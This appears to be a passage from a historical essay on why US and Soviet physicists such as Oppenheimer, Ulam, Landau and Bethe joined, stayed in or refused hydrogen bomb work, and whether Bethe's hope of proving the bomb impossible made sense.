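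Early in 1950, however, Oppenheimer publicly criticised how the government had reached its decision, which was less than two weeks old, while he was still chairman of the GAC. In *Fateful Decision*, his contribution to Eleanor Roosevelt's broadcast of 12 February, Oppenheimer (1950) argued that the public needed the relevant facts and that a country wholly guided by fear would fail. According to an essay on the hearing, also titled *The Oppenheimer Case*, a few months after Truman's order he offered to resign because he thought it might be wrong to chair a committee working on a program he had disapproved of. He remained chairman until his term ended in 1952.

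Oppenheimer did little at first to help the program find people. In March 1950 Bradbury complained that Oppenheimer had been "neutral" about recruitment. Bradbury thought that anyone who accepted a seat on the GAC had a responsibility not to be neutral or apathetic about the AEC's programs, whatever his personal feelings. Teller believed that a man like Conant or Oppenheimer could help or hurt recruitment a great deal just by talking informally to colleagues. Oppenheimer's statement that he never urged anyone to stay away may be true, but young theorists could still have drawn their own conclusions from his silence.

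Oppenheimer became more helpful over time. He supported Wheeler's plans for a Princeton project with what Wheeler gratefully called "fatherly advice". In the autumn of 1951, when Teller wanted a new leader for the hydrogen bomb work, Oppenheimer by his own account telephoned Bradbury about possibly returning to Los Alamos himself. Bradbury gave no sign of wanting the former director back. By then Oppenheimer considered the new design "technically sweet". He also came to doubt his original stand, and in 1957 he suggested to an interviewer that going along with Conant in October 1949 had been a mistake.

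Conant gave no such sign of regret. He, Oppenheimer and DuBridge attended their last GAC meeting on 14 June 1952, and in his diary that day he described ten and a half years' connection with "a bad business now threatening to become really bad". Galison and Bernstein quote no reason from him for staying so long. His opposition may have contributed to his defeat in the 1950 election for the presidency of the National Academy of Sciences. Wendell Latimer, a Berkeley chemist who supported the bomb, later told the FBI that he had helped to defeat Conant.

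If an opponent left the committee, a supporter of the bomb might take his seat. This was a practical reason to stay, although neither man is known to have given it. Cyril Smith, who had signed the same annex, eventually resigned, and Oppenheimer notes that he was succeeded by von Neumann, who had supported the bomb throughout. In May 1950 Senator McMahon's chief aide, William Borden, was already arguing that vacancies in the AEC should go to people who favoured the bomb.

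Some opponents who kept their posts later changed their minds. Henry Smyth voted against the bomb as an AEC commissioner in November 1949 and stayed in office. By September 1952 he was sketching ways to exploit the first test for its psychological effect. Working inside the program cannot fully explain this change, because it began before Truman's decision, when Smyth implied to the congressional committee on atomic energy that he might now support the weapon.

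### Ulam's argument for keeping the work with scientists

Ulam did not oppose the bomb, and wrote in his 1976 memoirs that he had never had moral doubts about working on it. He nevertheless made one of the clearest statements of the insider argument, which Galison and Bernstein quote at length. He wrote that people should not start projects that might lead to horrible ends, but that once the possibility exists, it is better to find out whether it is real. He thought it conceited to think that something cannot be done because you refuse to do it. He felt it was safer to leave such matters to scientists, who were used to judging objectively, than to demagogues, jingoists or well-meaning politicians who did not understand the technical side.

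He also argued that fission bombs could already do essentially the same kind of damage, that the Soviets would build hydrogen bombs anyway, and that weapons this destructive might make war less likely. He defended the calculations themselves by saying that nobody could reasonably call calculus bad because of what people did with it.

Ulam was right that one person's refusal seldom stops a project. It is much less obvious that the bomb was in safer hands because scientists worked on it. That would have required them to have some control over the weapon and better judgment than the politicians. In 1950 they had very little control, as Truman's two orders had shown.

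Scientists were not reliably more cautious than politicians either. In the autumn of 1949 Lilienthal noted reports that scientists at Los Alamos and Berkeley were "drooling with the prospect" of the Super, and that Lawrence thought there was nothing to think over. Teller, the best known scientist on the project, did not claim the responsibility Ulam had in mind. In a March 1950 article urging physicists to return to the weapons laboratories, he wrote that the American people and their representatives, not scientists, should decide whether to build a hydrogen bomb and how to use it. If Teller was right, having scientists build the bomb did not make its use any safer.

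Ulam's argument is stronger when applied to whether the bomb was possible. His calculations in 1950 cast doubt on the classical Super, and he recalled that the results once drove Teller to tears of frustration. The program needed people who would report such results, and Ulam did so although he did not oppose the weapon. This is some reason to want honest scientists on a dangerous project, but it does not show that they must oppose it.

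### The physicists who stayed away

Wheeler had been reluctant, though he was not an opponent either. He was on leave in Europe when the AEC asked him to join, and he put off deciding. Over breakfast in Copenhagen, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr asked him whether he imagined that Europe would be free of Soviet control without the atomic bomb. Wheeler left for Los Alamos and was soon trying to persuade others to join.

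Wheeler most wanted Richard Feynman, his former student, who had done brilliant work at wartime Los Alamos. In March 1950 Bradbury had already judged Feynman "pretty definitely 'no'", but Wheeler tried again a year later. In a letter of 29 March 1951 he argued that the country's best physicists should not be fooling around with improvements of a factor of two in atomic weapons when factors of five and twenty were within reach. If they did, he warned, the country might feel that it ought to hand weapon development to the generals. This is close to Ulam's argument, which concerned demagogues rather than generals. Wheeler also told Feynman that he would make a bigger proportional difference at Princeton than anywhere else in the national effort. He was appealing to Feynman's exceptional ability, whereas the usual excuse for joining was that somebody else would do the work anyway.

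Feynman, who was planning to spend the following year in Brazil, declined. Galison and Bernstein give no reason for his answer, and nothing in their account shows that he objected to the hydrogen bomb rather than to giving up his research. His absence was not decisive. Teller and Ulam had issued their report on the new design three weeks before Wheeler wrote to him, and the Mike test followed nineteen months later.

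Julian Schwinger of Harvard, another outstanding young theorist, also held back in 1950. Bradbury reported that Schwinger "won't come as things stand now" but might if Conant, Harvard's president, told him that it was appropriate to consider it. If Bradbury judged him correctly, Schwinger had no fixed objection and was looking to senior colleagues for guidance, so Conant's public silence mattered more than it seemed to.

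Weisskopf refused to join the effort. He had helped persuade Bethe to stay out in 1949, and he signed the physicists' statement against the bomb in February 1950. Both had started from much the same objection, but Bethe, who went back to Los Alamos that summer, had allowed an exception for war. Weisskopf is not known to have made one.

Einstein and the chemist Linus Pauling, two of the most famous opponents, had never worked on nuclear weapons, so they had no work to withdraw and could influence the program only through public opinion. At the end of January 1950, Americans split 48 per cent to 45 over whether to go ahead with the bomb or first seek an agreement on international control. By March, 68 per cent wanted to seek control first and 23 per cent did not. Galison and Bernstein do not show that the scientists caused the change, and most people still expected negotiations to fail. The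 shift had no visible effect on Truman, who gave his secret production order that same month.

The physicists who stayed away had a clearer effect on staffing. In April 1951 Wheeler wrote to Lawrence that he was dismayed at how few theorists were working on the bomb, and that since they would not come to the work, he would take the work to them. Even after the successful test of 1952, Strauss complained that the program had lagged because it was unpopular among some physicists and had a small staff. Strauss and Wheeler both wanted a bigger effort and had reason to stress the shortage, but the shortage was real. No single physicist could stop the bomb by refusing to work on it, but together the refusals made it harder to recruit replacements.

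### Lev Landau and work under coercion

Unlike these men, Lev Landau, perhaps the leading Soviet theoretical physicist, could not be sure that he would survive refusing. The secret police had arrested him before the war for belonging to an anti-Soviet group and held him for about a year. Pyotr Kapitsa, the director of his institute, helped get him released.

Historians of physics have long said that Landau worked on the Soviet bomb unwillingly and stopped once Stalin was dead. The best evidence is *Landau on Hungary and Bolshevik fascism*, a report that the KGB compiled for the Communist Party leadership in December 1957, drawing on informers and listening devices. Nobody has formally verified the English translation used here. According to the report, Landau described himself as "an educated slave" and was determined in 1952 to do as little weapons work as possible. He said that a reasonable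 person should stay as far away from it as he could, but should be very careful about how he refused. In January 1953 Landau, who was Jewish, told a friend that he would do only pure science if it were not for "Clause 5", the line in a Soviet passport that gave a person's ethnicity. He added that secret work gave him some influence.

In March 1955 the officials in charge called Landau in to discuss secret work again, together with the physicist Vitaly Ginzburg. On the way, Landau warned Ginzburg not to request his participation. At the meeting he persuaded those present that he should not take part and agreed to discuss the work occasionally, but he later told an informer that there would be no such discussions.

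Landau's reluctance is well supported, but the timing of his departure is less exact. He was still doing secret work in January 1953, Stalin died that March, and by the spring of 1955 Landau was out and refusing to return. This sequence is consistent with Landau leaving because Stalin had died, but does not prove it. The Soviet Union tested its first thermonuclear device in August 1953, and Landau may have left because he had finished his assigned calculations. The KGB also suggested that, in later years, he stayed out partly because he wanted permission to travel abroad.

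Landau's reluctance does not seem to have hurt his work. *L D Landau in the Soviet Atomic Project* (2008), a study based on the archives of the directorate that ran the program, credits him with an important contribution to the calculations behind the first Soviet atomic and hydrogen bombs. The KGB described him as hostile to the whole Soviet system but said he carried out specific tasks in good faith. When Weisskopf visited Moscow in May 1957, Landau told him that the physicist Igor Tamm had worked on both bombs, and that he had too, to a lesser extent. If Landau really did as little as he could from 1952 onwards, either he had already done the most important work or the little he did was still very useful.

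Because Landau was coerced, he had less to justify than an American opponent who joined. The American could have stayed at his university and been left mostly in peace, so he needed to show that joining would do some good. Americans faced pressure too. Strauss told Hoover that the Fuchs case would make many physicists very careful about what they said in public, but that pressure was much milder than the threat of prison. Landau took part mainly to protect himself, and such a threat excuses much that ambition or a vague hope of influence would not.

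It was possible to refuse even under Stalin. Kapitsa would not work on the atomic bomb under Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, and lost the directorship of his institute for it. Kapitsa survived, but Landau, who was Jewish and had already been arrested once, had good reason to expect worse. The bomb project also protected other physicists, because Stalin needed them to build it. The Independent's *Obituary* of the Soviet bomb designer Yuli Khariton repeats Landau's remark that the survival of Soviet physics was the first successful case of nuclear deterrence.

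Rosenbluth also linked his departure to Stalin's death. He had come to Los Alamos freely in 1950 because he feared that Stalin might get the hydrogen bomb first, and he said that he left the business around the time Stalin died. In 1953 he judged that the danger to his country had eased. For Landau, if the usual story is right, Stalin's death removed a personal threat.

The table summarizes these choices. It includes Ulam, who did not oppose the bomb, and Feynman and Schwinger, whose views on it are uncertain.

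| Person | Objection | What he did | Reason he gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrico Fermi | The weapon was evil, and added little to what atomic bombs could do | Calculated at Los Alamos from 1950 | None known for helping |
| Isidor Rabi | The same moral objection, with renunciation conditional on Soviet restraint | Consulted for Project Matterhorn; later chaired the GAC | None known; he had predicted that the work would go ahead regardless |
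| J. Robert Oppenheimer | The Soviets would follow; the bomb was a weapon against civilians | Chaired the GAC until 1952 | The president had decided, and the committee's job was to advise |
| James Conant | Moral; the bomb would also give false security | Stayed on the GAC until 1952 | None known; Lilienthal had asked members to stay |
| Stanislaw Ulam | None | Worked at Los Alamos throughout | Scientists were safer hands than demagogues or uninformed politicians |
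| Victor Weisskopf | Using the bomb would betray all standards of morality | Refused, and opposed it in public | The moral objection itself |
| Richard Feynman | None recorded | Declined in 1950 and 1951 | None recorded |
| Julian Schwinger | None recorded | Held back in 1950 | None recorded; Bradbury thought Conant's approval might persuade him |
| Lev Landau | Hostility to the Soviet state and to practical weapons work | Calculated for the Soviet bombs; had stopped by 1955 | His vulnerability as a Jew, and the influence that secret work gave him |

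## Joining in the hope of proving the bomb impossible

One reason Bethe gave for working on the hydrogen bomb was that he hoped to prove nobody, American or Soviet, could build it. Such a proof would have made both countries safer.

Bethe kept to this account when he published his 1954 essay in 1982 with some added remarks. Teller had told the FBI that Oppenheimer sent Bethe to Los Alamos to see whether the bomb was feasible. In *Comments on The History of the H-Bomb*, Bethe replied that nobody had sent him. He was a regular consultant to the laboratory, and Bradbury and Carson Mark, the head of its theoretical division, had urged him to come. He agreed that he "would have much preferred" the bomb to turn out impossible, and added that he had been happy when a calculation by Ulam in the early summer of 1950 made the original design look doubtful.

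### What a proof could change

Bethe's plan was attractive because proof that the hydrogen bomb was physically impossible would have meant that the Soviet Union could not build one either. Unlike a treaty, which Stalin could break, this limit would have required no inspections of Soviet laboratories.

But a proof does not make a weapon impossible. If no hydrogen bomb could work, neither country would ever have one, whether or not Bethe proved it. If some design could work, any supposed proof of impossibility would be wrong, and it might be dangerous. If the Americans believed it and stopped while the Soviets carried on, the Soviet Union might get the bomb first, which was the one danger that Bethe thought could justify building it.

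A proof that the bomb was impossible could save two governments a great deal of money and fear. A strong negative result, even one that fell short of proof, might also persuade them to stop looking before anybody found a design that worked. This is the best argument for Bethe's plan. It could succeed only if the result covered every promising design, not just the one under discussion, and both governments heard about it and believed it.

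### The calculations of 1950

The classical Super would work only if a fission bomb could ignite some of the fuel and the burning could then spread through the rest. When Truman gave his order in January 1950, nobody had calculated either step properly.

Fitzpatrick (1998), in *Igniting the Light Elements*, a history of the Los Alamos program, describes how the laboratory finally did so. Its theorists had prepared a detailed calculation for a new electronic computer at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, but the computer was not ready. So Ulam and Cornelius Everett, a mathematician from the University of Wisconsin, simplified the problem and worked on it with slide rules, helped by people operating desk calculators. They used a new statistical technique, the Monte Carlo method, which estimates the outcome of a complicated process by working through many random samples of it.

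By the end of February they had found that the version they were studying would fizzle because Teller had badly underestimated the tritium needed. Ulam went to Princeton to discuss the result with von Neumann, and Fermi later joined them. Von Neumann could see no remedy except more tritium. Josephine Elliott, Françoise Ulam and Joan Houston then worked through a second version with considerably more of it, which also failed to ignite.

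The need for more tritium made the bomb expensive, because the reactors could have been making plutonium instead, but it did not make the bomb impossible. Galison and Bernstein report that by early summer the estimated cost of the reactors alone had reached a quarter of a billion dollars. In *Memorandum on the History of Thermonuclear Program*, a secret report for the AEC's chairman, Bethe (1952) wrote that Ulam's figures made the program's "economic soundness" highly questionable. An economic objection might not deter a government that thought its survival was at stake.

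In June Teller called a special meeting about the results, where Ulam said the prospects looked "miserable". Bethe was there too. According to Fitzpatrick, he had come to Los Alamos to consult on fission weapons, but he looked over the hand calculations and agreed that the design would probably not ignite without far more tritium.

The minutes that Fitzpatrick cites for this meeting are dated 21 June 1950, four days before North Korea invaded the South. If the date is right, Bethe was discussing the hydrogen bomb again before the war usually given as the reason for his return, and only four months after promising Bradbury to stay out of such discussions. At the meeting he heard the news he had been hoping for. Perhaps the chance of proving the classical Super unworkable attracted him as much as the war did, although he never said so.

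Much of the case against the classical Super was complete before Bethe started work on it. If he joined to make sure that somebody looked for the bomb's flaws, others had already done so. In his own histories, he credits the decisive calculations to Ulam, Everett and Fermi, says that other members of the theoretical division confirmed them, and claims none for himself.

A second group checked the ignition problem on ENIAC, an early electronic computer at Aberdeen, Maryland. The group included von Neumann, his wife Klára, and the married Los Alamos physicists Foster and Cerda Evans. Their first results agreed with the hand calculations. They gave up that summer, partly because the results were discouraging and partly because the laboratory's contract for time on the machine had run out.

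Fermi, whose reasons for helping are unknown, arrived in the summer and took up the other half of the problem with Ulam. They assumed that somebody had found a way to ignite the deuterium, and asked whether it would keep burning. Elliott and Miriam Planck did the arithmetic for four sets of assumptions, and the burning died out in every case. Fermi and Ulam reported this cautiously, noting that the reaction might do better if deuterium fused much more readily than experiments had indicated, but new measurements at Los Alamos the next year showed that it fused less readily.

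These results were bad for the classical Super, but they did not prove it impossible. In May 1950 Mark told the congressional committee on atomic energy that some of his colleagues were joking that deuterium would make good fire insulation, but that nobody could be sure until a computer had worked through the whole problem. Two years later Bethe still called the Fermi–Ulam calculations "not definitive", though he expected the design to be impractical even if a full calculation turned out favourably. Hirsch and Mathews (1990) report in *The H-Bomb* that a detailed computation many years later suggested that the burning might just be able to sustain itself, although the problem of igniting it remained. Los Alamos never proved even this one design impossible, but it had good reason to think the design a poor use of its reactors.

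The calculations might also have had much more effect if somebody had done them sooner. Fitzpatrick records that in January 1949 Ulam suggested putting 50 or 100 people with desk calculators on the problem for six months. Los Alamos did not have enough people. But Bethe told Hirsch and Mathews that the 1950 calculations "could have been done earlier", because the data were available. Richard Garwin, a physicist who worked on the measurements, thought the measurements could have been made earlier too. He suspected that some people, perhaps including Teller, had preferred optimistic numbers to facts.

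A negative result in October 1949 would have reached the GAC while it was deciding what to advise. Instead, the committee had to argue against a weapon it thought more likely than not to succeed. By the time Ulam and Everett showed that it probably would not, Truman had announced the program, and by the spring Los Alamos was working six days a week. An opponent who wanted to stop the bomb by proving it impossible would have done better to start before the government committed itself. Bethe, a consultant at Los Alamos since 1946, might have been able to do this, but he did not yet oppose the bomb in those years.

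### The program carries on

The GAC discussed the bad news in September 1950. The chemist Willard Libby, the chemical engineer Walter Whitman and the oil executive Eger Murphree had by then replaced Fermi, Seaborg and Hartley Rowe, whose terms had ended. Most of the committee doubted that the Super would work soon, if at all. Fission weapons were improving quickly, and the members advised that preparations for thermonuclear tests in 1951 should not get in the way of this work. They reported misgivings about the value of the intensive effort on the Super and regretted that it was already interfering with work on fission weapons.

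They were gloomier still when they met again at the end of October. Mark presented the hand calculations and von Neumann the results from ENIAC. Teller objected that both sets of calculations had simplified the problem too much, and that a fuller treatment might be more encouraging. Fermi replied that better calculations would probably only confirm the poor results. The AEC's official history, which Galison and Bernstein quote, says that Teller "could offer little more than determination".

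At this point Bethe's hope was probably the closest it ever came to being fulfilled. But nobody in charge had concluded that a hydrogen bomb was impossible. In mid-November Bradbury told the AEC that people at his laboratory felt intuitively certain that they could build a Super, though at a daunting cost. He thought it unwise to pursue the design further for the moment, because the laboratory had to prepare tests for the spring.

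One of those tests, code-named George, would use a fission bomb to set off fusion in a small amount of deuterium and tritium. Bethe recalled that almost everybody expected it to succeed but thought it irrelevant, because it would not solve the problems Ulam and Fermi had found. Los Alamos prepared for it at full speed anyway. Bethe mentioned this to defend the laboratory against the charge that it had stalled, but it also counts against his own plan, because the government kept the program going despite having the strongest negative results it was likely to get. Teller spent the winter proposing complicated ways to save the Super and asked for at least another year after George to try them.

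Opponents who reported bad news also risked not being believed. Early in 1951 Strauss, who had left the AEC, complained that men who had once objected to the bomb on moral grounds were now seizing on scientific objections. He compared relying on them to giving an army to a commander who did not want to fight. The calculations of 1950 were hard to dismiss this way because Ulam had no moral objection to the bomb and von Neumann actively supported it. Strauss would have found the same numbers much easier to ignore if Bethe alone had produced them.

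Sometime between December 1950 and February 1951 (accounts differ on the date), Ulam was trying to make fission weapons more efficient when he thought of using one fission bomb to compress the material in another. He realized that the same approach might work for fusion fuel and took it to Teller, who found a better way to produce the compression. The fission bomb in the classical Super had only to heat the fuel, but in the new design it also compressed it, which made the fuel burn far more efficiently and removed the need for so much tritium. Bethe wrote that the concept surprised him about as much as the discovery of fission had surprised physicists in 1939. That spring he stopped hoping for a proof that the bomb was impossible, and by June he was helping to explain the design to the GAC.

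### Refuting one design and refuting them all

The classical Super still looked hopeless, and Bethe still thought so in 1952. Ulam and Fermi had not made a mistake, but showing that one design fails does not rule out the others.

Suppose, using numbers invented for illustration, that in early 1950 the known design has a 40 per cent chance of working, and that there is an independent 20 per cent chance that some other design, which nobody has thought of yet, would work. The chance that both fail is 0.6 × 0.8, or 48 per cent, so the chance that a hydrogen bomb is possible is 52 per cent. If somebody then proves that the known design cannot work, the chance that a bomb is possible drops to 20 per cent.

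If the refutation is good but not conclusive, as in 1950, the chance stays a little higher. Suppose the known design still has a 5 per cent chance of working. The probability that both designs fail is then 0.95 × 0.8, or 76 per cent, which leaves a 24 per cent chance that a bomb is possible. Someone who hopes the weapon is impossible should be pleased that the figure has fallen by more than half, but a government that fears its enemy will get the weapon first is unlikely to feel safe at one in four, or at one in five.

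The assumption of independence could be wrong in either direction. If the known design fails because of an obstacle that any design would face, the others are less likely to work too. If the failure shows physicists what a better design would have to do, it may help them find one.

To reduce the chance to zero, Bethe would have needed a general argument that covered every possible arrangement of the materials. Conservation of energy, for example, rules out every design for a perpetual motion machine. No comparable principle ruled out the hydrogen bomb. Physicists knew that fusion released energy and hardly doubted that a mixture of deuterium and tritium would burn if it got hot enough. They did not know whether some arrangement would burn enough fuel before the energy escaped, and the answer depended on the arrangement. Bethe's histories never describe a general argument or an attempt to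 find one.

Some alternatives were already known in 1950. Teller had invented a second type of thermonuclear weapon, the Alarm Clock, in August 1946. The laboratory worked on it until the end of 1947 but could not find a practical way to build it, and Teller wrote a very pessimistic report. The ideas of 1950 and 1951 then made it look practical, so by 1952 Bethe listed a revised version as one of the two promising routes to a large thermonuclear weapon. In August 1950 Teller and Wheeler reported that it was still impossible to say whether any thermonuclear weapon would prove feasible. They were pleading for more support, but they were right, and this uncertainty was a problem for anyone who hoped to prove the bomb impossible.

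A better defence of Bethe's plan is that people are less likely to think of a new design once they have stopped looking for one. Bethe wrote in 1952 that Ulam and Fermi's calculations "would have led nearly every scientist to give up the thermonuclear program altogether", and that only Teller's persistence had kept it alive. If the government had closed the program in the autumn of 1950, Ulam might still have had his idea about fission weapons the following winter, but perhaps nobody would have been ready to apply it to fusion.

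On this view, Bethe needed only a result discouraging enough to end the search, not a proof. But Truman and the AEC would decide whether to end it, and Teller, Strauss and the congressional committee were urging them to continue. Such a result also would not have ended the search in the Soviet Union.

### An accident or the next step?

How reasonable it was for Bethe to hope in 1950 that the bomb would prove impossible depends on whether the Teller–Ulam idea was a fluke. If it was, he had made a sensible bet and was unlucky, but if it was the next step for a competent program, he should have expected somebody to take it.

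Bethe argued in 1952 that the discovery of a workable design depended on three strokes of luck. First, the designers of the George test chose, largely by accident, the one of three ways to ignite its fuel that also compressed it, which led people at the laboratory to study how fusion fuel behaves at high density. Second, Teller made a bold extrapolation from their results. Third, Ulam had his idea about fission weapons at just the right time. Bethe thought a thorough investigation could have missed any of these steps.

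Teller disagreed. In a reply that August, he wrote that the main principle had come out of the thermonuclear program itself and that participants had stated it at the 1946 conference on the bomb. He thought the new design followed naturally from what people already knew. Decades later, in memoirs quoted in *The spark of the Super* (Chadwick, 2026), he similarly dismissed Ulam's suggestion as "far from original" because various people had proposed compression before.

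Both men had reasons to argue as they did. In 1952 Bethe was defending Los Alamos against the charge that it had moved too slowly, and the charge fails if nobody could have hurried the crucial idea. He also wanted to show that Fuchs could not have given the Soviet Union a workable bomb. Teller had campaigned for a second weapons laboratory, which the AEC established that July, and it was easier to justify if Los Alamos had neglected an idea that was already available. Fuchs had attended the 1946 conference, so Teller's version also made the Soviet danger look more urgent.

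Fitzpatrick writes that radiation implosion (compression by a fission bomb's radiation) was not new in 1951, and the documents support Teller on this point. Teller had coined the name while planning the George test, whose device drew on a proposal that von Neumann and Fuchs had supposedly made in 1946. Chadwick, a senior manager at Los Alamos, also mentions a recent argument by the physicist Jonathan Katz that some ideas in the Teller–Ulam report appear in an earlier paper by their colleague Emil Konopinski. Garwin, who worked on the first full-scale device, said that Ulam had provoked Teller into doing a real calculation, and that Teller then "thought of something everyone should have known".

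Teller had been trying to make a hydrogen bomb work for almost ten years, but in October 1950, when he badly needed a new idea to offer the GAC, he had none. Hirsch and Mathews report that he and others may have realized as early as 1946 that compression would help, but had no way to produce enough. According to Bethe, Teller was thinking of ordinary explosives. Chadwick points out that Teller's memoirs leave out the new part of Ulam's suggestion, which was to use a separate bomb to get much stronger compression.

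Bethe is probably right that nobody could have predicted that the idea would come in early 1951, but this does not mean it might never have come. Several parts of it were already known at Los Alamos, where a group of exceptionally able people were working on closely related problems. Bethe thought it remarkable that the idea came so soon after full-scale work resumed. He attributed this to luck, but it could equally mean that the idea was not very hard to find once enough people were looking.

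His comparison with fission has the same weakness. Fission astonished physicists, but laboratories in Rome, Paris and Berlin had been bombarding uranium with neutrons for years, and one of them was likely to notice it eventually. In the 1954 essay Bethe called such discoveries miracles and warned officials that it would be folly to count on them. The warning is sensible for anyone funding a project that needs such a discovery, but a person who hopes that a weapon is impossible has to count on no such discovery being made in any country for as long as people keep looking.

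Bethe's claim that the idea was an accident also partly conflicts with his reason for helping to build the bomb afterwards. In a 1993 interview with Rhodes, he said he had assumed that Soviet physicists could find the design too. Yet in 1952 he had written that it would be "a most remarkable coincidence" if the Soviet project had taken a similar course. The two statements can be reconciled, since he also wrote in 1952 that nobody could predict whether or when the Soviets would make a similar invention, and a cautious person might race against even a modest chance. But if the idea was a fluke, the Soviets were less likely to find it, which made the race less urgent.

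Bethe believed that Teller's desperation between October 1950 and January 1951 "stimulated him to an invention" that he might not have made in calmer conditions. If so, the calculations that had made Bethe happy helped to produce the bomb, because they showed that the old design was hopeless and forced its most determined supporter to look for another. This can only be part of the explanation, because Ulam was not in despair and had been working on something else. But projects often benefit from finding out early that their first design does not work, so someone who joins a project hoping it will fail may help it by supplying careful criticism, as a good supporter would.

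### Would the Soviet Union have stopped?

Even if Ulam had never had his idea and Los Alamos had ended 1951 with an overwhelming case against the hydrogen bomb, Bethe's reasoning would hold only if the Soviet Union had stopped pursuing the bomb as well.

The American results were secret, so Soviet physicists could have learned from them only through spies. Publishing them would have revealed a good deal about American weapons research, and it might not have convinced Stalin, who had every reason to suspect a trick when his rival announced that a weapon was impossible. Bethe himself came to see some advantage in silence. In a letter sent with his 1952 memorandum, which Hirsch and Mathews quote, he wrote that if the Soviets had followed the 1946 design, "we can only be happy", because they would have wasted a lot of effort on something with no military value. This attitude is reasonable for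 someone in a race, but it is the opposite of sharing a proof to make both sides safer.

Soviet physicists might have reached the same conclusion on their own. Bethe argued that a program based on what Fuchs knew "must have led to the same failure". That failure would have shown them that the classical Super was a bad design without proving that a good one was impossible. The Americans had not given up when they made the same discovery.

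The Soviet program also began too early for an American proof to have kept it from starting. In a 1954 essay, Bethe doubted Strauss's claim that the Soviets had started well before the United States. Herbert York, the first director of the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, reprinted the essay in 1988 and corrected him, writing that the Soviets were by then known to have begun in 1949, if not earlier. Soviet physicists had therefore been at work for months at least when Ulam and Everett finished their first calculation.

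The Soviets were also not relying on the classical Super. In August 1953 they tested a device that got part of its energy from fusion. Bethe, who chaired the American committee that analysed the debris, insisted in 1982 that this "was not a true H-bomb". The Soviets tested their first true H-bomb in late 1955, three years after Mike. The 1953 device was of a different type from the design that Ulam and Fermi had refuted, so even a perfect proof that the classical Super could not work would have had no bearing on it.

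The test would also have put great pressure on an American government that had given up the bomb. Strauss maintained that the 1953 device was a genuine hydrogen bomb that an aircraft could deliver, and used this to argue that the American program had been necessary and urgent. If the United States had stopped in 1950 because its physicists thought the weapon impossible, he could have said that the Soviets had just proved them wrong. Bethe could have replied that the device was a different kind of weapon, but he would have had to explain a technical distinction, based on secret evidence, to a frightened public.

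An American halt might still have slowed the Soviet Union in another way. Hirsch and Mathews argue that Soviet scientists could have learned from Mike's fallout that its fuel had been strongly compressed, which was the key to the design. Bethe told them that a good group would need about three years to absorb this clue and build a bomb. He thought this was probably what happened but said he could not prove it. York had written in 1976 that without the American test the Soviet bomb would very probably have come "very much later".

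If they were right, a discouraging American result could have delayed the Soviet bomb even if nobody in Moscow had heard of it. The United States would have stopped work, there would have been no Mike test and no fallout from it, and Soviet physicists would have had to find the idea unaided. The best plausible outcome of Bethe's plan was therefore a delay of unknown length, which depended on the Americans not resuming work after August 1953.

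The evidence that the Soviets learned the design from American fallout is not strong. Hirsch and Mathews wrote while Soviet weapons files were still closed, and they admit they did not know whether the Soviets had used the fallout. Chadwick, writing 36 years later, says that the Soviet Union and Britain made comparable progress independently, but does not explain how. For Britain, this contradicts Bethe, who said British scientists told him in 1960 that they had got the idea from the debris of the 1955 Soviet test. If the Soviets did find the design independently, they would have built the first hydrogen bomb had the United States stopped, probably around when they actually built theirs. Bethe thought in 1954 that the United States could have lived with this, but it was not what he had hoped to achieve by joining.

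In the same essay, Bethe wrote that he would have preferred an agreement not to develop the hydrogen bomb. In 1949 neither the United States nor the Soviet Union knew whether it could make one, and he thought such an agreement might have kept them in this "blissful state of ignorance" for a long time. The agreement would have worked best if people stopped investigating whether the bomb was possible, but Bethe had gone to Los Alamos to help find out.

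## Working on the bomb after it proved feasible

Bethe had joined the hydrogen bomb effort hoping to find that the bomb would not work. In the spring of 1951, the Teller–Ulam design made it likely that it would, so his original reason for helping was gone. He could have returned to Cornell and left the work to the bomb's supporters, but he spent more time on it over the next eighteen months than he had before.

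Bethe testified for the defence in April 1954 at the hearing on Oppenheimer's loyalty. *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (Polenberg, 2002) reprints much of the testimony. Bethe told the board that when the Korean War broke out he decided to put "a full effort" into Los Alamos work, including thermonuclear weapons, and offered to do it both at the laboratory and at home in Ithaca. From then on he worked on the bomb almost continuously, though usually part time.

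Herbert Marks, one of Oppenheimer's lawyers, asked Bethe whether trying to show that the bomb would not work had been essential to discovering what would. Bethe first said yes, then conceded that Teller had managed without it. His first answer helps explain why he did not have to change course abruptly in 1951. A theorist calculating which arrangements of the fuel fail needs the same methods and data as one looking for an arrangement that works.

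### The Princeton meeting of June 1951

Los Alamos presented the new design to the GAC and the AEC in Princeton in mid-June 1951, at a meeting chaired by Oppenheimer. Gordon Dean, who had sided with Strauss in the AEC's 1949 vote and had since become its chairman, testified that this was the first time everybody who could contribute had sat around one table. After two days, he said, everyone there was convinced they had an idea that looked feasible. Within four days he had committed the AEC to a new plant it had no money budgeted for. He recalled that the bickering stopped and that Oppenheimer was "almost thrilled".

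Bethe remembered it much the same way. He testified that he was convinced as soon as he heard of the invention, and that Oppenheimer supported the program wholeheartedly at the meeting. In his 1954 essay, Bethe denied that the mood was gloomy when the meeting began. Most of the participants already knew something about the design, and many scientists besides Teller helped explain it. The GAC then went further than Los Alamos in recommending money for the work.

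Oppenheimer gave the best-known explanation for this change of mood. He told the board that the 1951 program was "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that". The 1949 program had been a tortured thing, he said, and people could argue that they did not want the bomb even if they could have it. After 1951, in his account, the remaining issues were the military, political and humane ones of what to do with the bomb once the country had it.

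This leaves out whether the country should have the bomb at all, the question the GAC had tried to answer in October 1949. Oppenheimer had signed the annex that said such a bomb should never be produced, largely because of what it would do to civilians. A better design makes that objection more pressing, because the weapon is more likely to exist. Yet Bethe's essay quotes a statement from the hearing that the GAC would never have opposed the bomb if this design had been proposed in 1949.

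If that is true, the signers' moral objections depended on their technical doubts more than the annexes suggest. But Oppenheimer's security clearance was at stake in 1954, so he had good reason to make his earlier opposition sound technical. The annex is better evidence of what he thought in 1949, because he signed it that year, before anyone had charged him with anything.

### From a disproof to a race

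Marks asked Bethe whether he would have felt differently about the work in 1949 if the new design had already existed. Bethe found this hard to answer but thought he might have. In *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, he said that once the bomb looked feasible, he wanted the United States to have it "first and as soon as possible".

This reason fits well enough with Bethe's original one. He had wanted to prove that the bomb could not be built or, if it could, for the United States to build it first. He could also try to win the race while regretting that it had begun. In the 1954 essay he wrote that once the Americans had announced their program, the Soviet Union had no choice but to follow. Soviet work had started before the announcement, but Bethe did not know this when he wrote.

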